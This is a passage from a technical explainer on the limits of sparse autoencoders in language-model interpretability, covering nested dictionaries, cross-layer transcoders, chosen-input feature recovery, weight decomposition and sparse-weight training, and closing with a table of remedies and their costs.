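The error floor is a constant estimated by extending a fitted curve beyond the sizes anyone measured. It is not a proven limit, because a slightly different curve could fit the same points and keep falling. Engels and colleagues found that part of the error shrinks when more latents can be active, so the floor for 60 active latents may not hold for 200. The floor also doesn't follow from the minimum overlap between feature directions. As Shi and colleagues explain, that bound concerns linear readouts and the number of features in the network,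 while the curve describes a nonlinear encoder and the number of latents a researcher chose.

Some of the unexplained variance may be noise rather than features, in which case a dictionary that leaves it out hasn't merged anything by doing so. Leo Gao and colleagues, who also needed a constant to fit the errors of their TopK SAEs, suggested that activations include an unstructured part resembling noise. For comparison, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data. The error scaled with dictionary size with an exponent of about −0.04, against −0.26 for GPT-2 Small, so doubling the dictionary reduces the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on real activations.

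But the remainder can also hold the difference that a merged latent has lost. In the earlier example of a tool that reports only the total f₁ + f₂, the remainder has opposite signs for the two features, so a probe on it could tell them apart without a new dictionary.

The residual in this example is a linear function of the activation vector. Engels and colleagues tested how well a linear function of the activation vector predicts the residual of real SAEs, and found an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72, with lower values for larger dictionaries. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed about the same size. They attribute the predictable part largely to features the SAE hasn't learned yet, and the rest mostly to errors the SAE itself introduces. If they are right, adding latents reduces only the error from unlearned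 features.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. A new SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the rest, and its latents were somewhat easier to interpret. When the researchers added artificial noise to an SAE's output, their estimate of the SAE's own errors also rose. But a similar test with random feature directions did not work as expected, so the split between the two parts depends on assumptions about how the features are arranged.

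Training on this scale takes a lot of compute. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, Google DeepMind used more than 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3. Many latents may also go unused. In a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million were ever active. SAEs can also use latents where they do little good. Shi and colleagues describe one that used 593 latents for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, although changing that direction barely affected the model's output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used only two latents for that cluster. A larger dictionary also creates more opportunities for absorption, which needs a different remedy.

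### Nested dictionaries

Absorption happens because a specific latent can replace a general latent on some inputs without making reconstruction worse. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, prevent this by training the early part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. In their largest SAEs, which have 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 must do this, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors from these groups and the full dictionary.

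The earlier example of "short" (a + b, 5% of inputs) and other words starting with S (a, 20% of inputs) shows the effect. Suppose the dictionary has two latents, and the first must also reconstruct the activations alone:

| First latent | Squared error alone | Squared error with both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a, silent on "short" | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Direction a, active on every S word | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
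| Direction a + 0.11b, active on every S word | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the error with both latents in use, so it doesn't penalize the absorbing solution in the top row. Under the nested loss, that solution is the worst of the three, unless a heavy sparsity penalty outweighs the difference. But nesting replaces absorption with a small amount of hedging, so even the best solution is slightly wrong. It mixes a little of "short" into the first latent because this lowers the error when that latent is used alone.

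Bussmann and colleagues compared nested and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents. Nesting reduced the absorption rate for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, and the average number of latents needed to represent a letter from three to one. It also reduced the share of variance explained from 72% to 70% and made training take about 50% longer, which is a good trade for anyone who needs reliable general latents.

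The advantage of nested SAEs is less certain outside the first-letter task. They also did much better at removing spurious correlations, but Chanin advises researchers to abandon that metric. In models trained on board games, where the true properties are known, Shi and colleagues report no clear difference between nested SAEs and other designs. Nested SAEs also recovered few features in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, although those features had no hierarchy for nesting to capture.

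Training gives the early places in the dictionary to features that greatly reduce reconstruction error, although the method assumes those places should go to general features. A general feature that is rare or weak may therefore end up among the later latents, where more specific ones can still absorb it. A hierarchy in the finished dictionary is also poor evidence that the network has one, because the training method imposed it.

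### Reading several layers together

If a feature persists through many layers, a separate SAE for each layer has to learn it again. Two features may also be easier to separate in one layer than in another. A *cross-layer transcoder* reads the running activation vector at one layer and uses each latent to help rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues built one with ten million latents for an 18-layer language model in 2025.

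To explain the model's answer to a prompt, Shi and colleagues trace paths from the input tokens through the latents to the output. Error nodes hold whatever the transcoder doesn't reconstruct, so that the total still equals the model's real output. The *replacement score* is the share of paths, weighted by strength, that avoid the error nodes. They report that this score rose from 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer to 0.61 with the cross-layer version, using the same total number of latents.

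Most of this gain probably comes from shorter paths. The average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, because one latent could replace a chain of copies of the same feature. A related score for individual connections barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.80. If we treat that score as the chance that each step avoids an error node, the expected replacement scores are

0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60,

close to the measured values. The cross-layer version is much better at avoiding duplicates, but the scores give little reason to think that it separates features the other version had merged.

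Even then, 39% of the weighted paths still pass through errors. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one token to another. When the same group applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they judged that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Adding information from earlier in the network may not recover what an SAE misses, either. Engels and colleagues used the SAE outputs from the components just before layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to predict the error of the SAE at that layer. The outputs from each component explained only about 6–10% of the total error.

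### Choosing the inputs

If two features always occur together in the training text, an SAE has no evidence that they are separate. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, studies what a researcher can learn by choosing the inputs instead. The researcher picks any vector x and receives a slightly noisy value of

f(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + … + σₙ(vₙ · x).

Each vᵢ is an unknown feature direction of length 1, and each σᵢ is an unknown response to the amount of that feature. Liu gives an efficient algorithm that finds every direction whose response is not degenerate and reconstructs f, even when features outnumber dimensions.

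Liu's algorithm searches among the frequencies that make up f. A term such as σ₁(v₁ · x) changes only along v₁, so the waves that make it up all run in that direction. On a map of frequencies they lie on one line through the centre, and f occupies n such lines, one for each feature. The algorithm repeatedly narrows the region where a line could be. Two lines 10 degrees apart are close near the centre but further apart at higher frequencies, so the algorithm can separate even similar features if their responses contain enough high frequencies, as responses with a sharp bend, like that of a ReLU, do.

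The theorem needs a condition because linear responses can merge. If the first two terms were v₁ · x and 2v₂ · x, their sum would be (v₁ + 2v₂) · x, a single response along a single direction, and no choice of inputs could separate the two terms.

In a language model, a researcher can write any vector into a layer and record what happens, without finding a text that produces it. It is harder to meet the method's other requirement, that the rest of the network respond to each feature separately and add up the results. A simple MLP with one layer of neurons meets it, but the directions are then just the neurons' input weights, which the researcher can look up. Features that several neurons or layers process together would be more useful to recover, but they may not fit the formula. Liu has shown that superposition alone doesn't make the directions impossible to recover efficiently, but it is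 still unknown whether the method can recover a language model's features.

### Decomposing the weights

Another approach divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025 and used it to recover known mechanisms from toy networks, including some with superposition. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report that a successor called VPD works on a small language model.

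VPD decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of pieces. Each piece reads the activation vector along one direction and writes the result along another, and a matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns. A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token. Training searches for a decomposition in which the model needs few pieces at a time and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, doesn't change the output.

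The last requirement discourages splitting. Suppose a matrix reads the direction for the letter L and writes a vector r. We could try to split this operation into two pieces that read the same direction, one writing c₁r for capital letters and the other writing c₂r for lowercase ones. The pieces must add up to the original weights, so c₁ + c₂ = 1. On a capital letter, removing the lowercase piece must not change the output, so c₁ must be 1. The same argument for lowercase letters requires c₂ to be 1, which contradicts the sum. An SAE can split the feature because its encoder switches one latent off.

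Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into up to 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. In a separate comparison, they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times that number. Shi and colleagues report that between about 6,500 and 7,000 pieces stayed in use, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew with the dictionary. This is good evidence of less splitting than in transcoders.

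Merging is still possible, and the researchers found signs of it. Some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation vector pointed along the piece's reading direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Pieces that write the same vector can also merge without becoming more complex. If one piece reads v₁ and writes r, and another reads v₂ and writes r, their sum is a single piece that reads v₁ + v₂ and writes r.

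To discourage this, VPD charges frequently used pieces slightly more per use. If two computations each occur on 500 tokens and never together, keeping them separate costs

2 × 500 × log₂(501) ≈ 8,970,

while merging them costs 1,000 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 9,970. The separate version is about 10% cheaper. Without this term, both would cost the same.

The decomposition loses a good deal of accuracy. With all the pieces in place, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original 2.71. With only the pieces the method marked as needed, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached after 8–12% of its training. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents had a similar effect, setting that model back to about 10% of its training.

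The requirement that any combination of unneeded pieces be removable also holds only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination and scored how far the model's predictions moved from the original, with zero meaning no change. The score was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but the argument against splitting rests on this requirement, and a failure this large weakens it. The models that Gemma Scope provides SAEs for are also 30 to 400 times larger than this one.

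### Training with sparse weights

All these methods try to interpret a network after training. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. A neuron with few inputs can combine fewer things, and a researcher has fewer connections to trace. Such a neuron can still respond to two unrelated features, but the merging is easier to spot.

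Sparser weights make the model worse at its task, and developers would have to accept that loss from the start. A new model with sparse weights also doesn't directly explain the ordinary models already in use.

### When the activation vectors are identical

If two combinations of features produce the same activation vector, no method can tell them apart from that vector alone. The layer with h = f₁ − f₂, for example, outputs 0 both when neither feature is on and when both are. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, guessing "neither" is right in 9,801 out of 9,802 such cases, but the guess relies entirely on how rarely the features occur together.

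Reading an earlier layer may still distinguish f₁ from f₂, for example if that layer stores them in separate neurons. This shows what information was present at that layer, not what the network can use later. After the collision, further processing of that token can depend on the difference only if the information also reached another token, from which attention can bring it back. The other tokens in the layer where the collision occurs are therefore worth checking, as well as the earlier layers.

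Texts that contain only the first feature produce an activation of 1, and texts that contain only the second produce −1, which shows that the layer represents both features even though it can't always separate them. A researcher can also remove the first feature from the original text and run the model again. If both features were present, the activation changes from 0 to −1, and if neither was, it stays at 0. This test requires comparing two activation vectors and making an edit that removes one feature without affecting the other.

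If no layer, token or edited input shows a difference, the network probably never represented one, and a better tool won't find it.

| Limit | Remedy | Condition | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe's labels mix two concepts | New labels or another token | Examples of each concept without the other | Labelling work; covers only concepts named in advance |
| An encoder misreads a good dictionary | Solving for each input | Accurate directions and few active features | Many rounds of calculation per vector |
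| Too few latents | A larger dictionary | Enough examples and a suitable number of active latents | More computation, splitting and absorption |
| Specific latents absorb general ones | A nested dictionary | General features that reduce the error enough to be learned early | About 50% more training time, slightly worse reconstruction and some hedging |
| Separate dictionaries relearn a feature in every layer | A cross-layer transcoder | Features that persist across layers | Attention remains unexplained, and 39% of weighted paths still involve errors |
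| Features always occur together in the data | Chosen inputs | Separate, nonlinear responses that add up | Many queries; unproven on language models |
| A dictionary splits features as it grows | Weight decomposition | Computations that need few pieces at a time | Less accurate predictions; tested only on small models |
| Neurons have too many connections to trace | Training with sparse weights | Control over the model's training | Lower capability |
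| Two feature patterns collide | None for that vector; check other layers, tokens or inputs | The difference survives somewhere else | Extra runs, and the network may no longer be able to use the difference |
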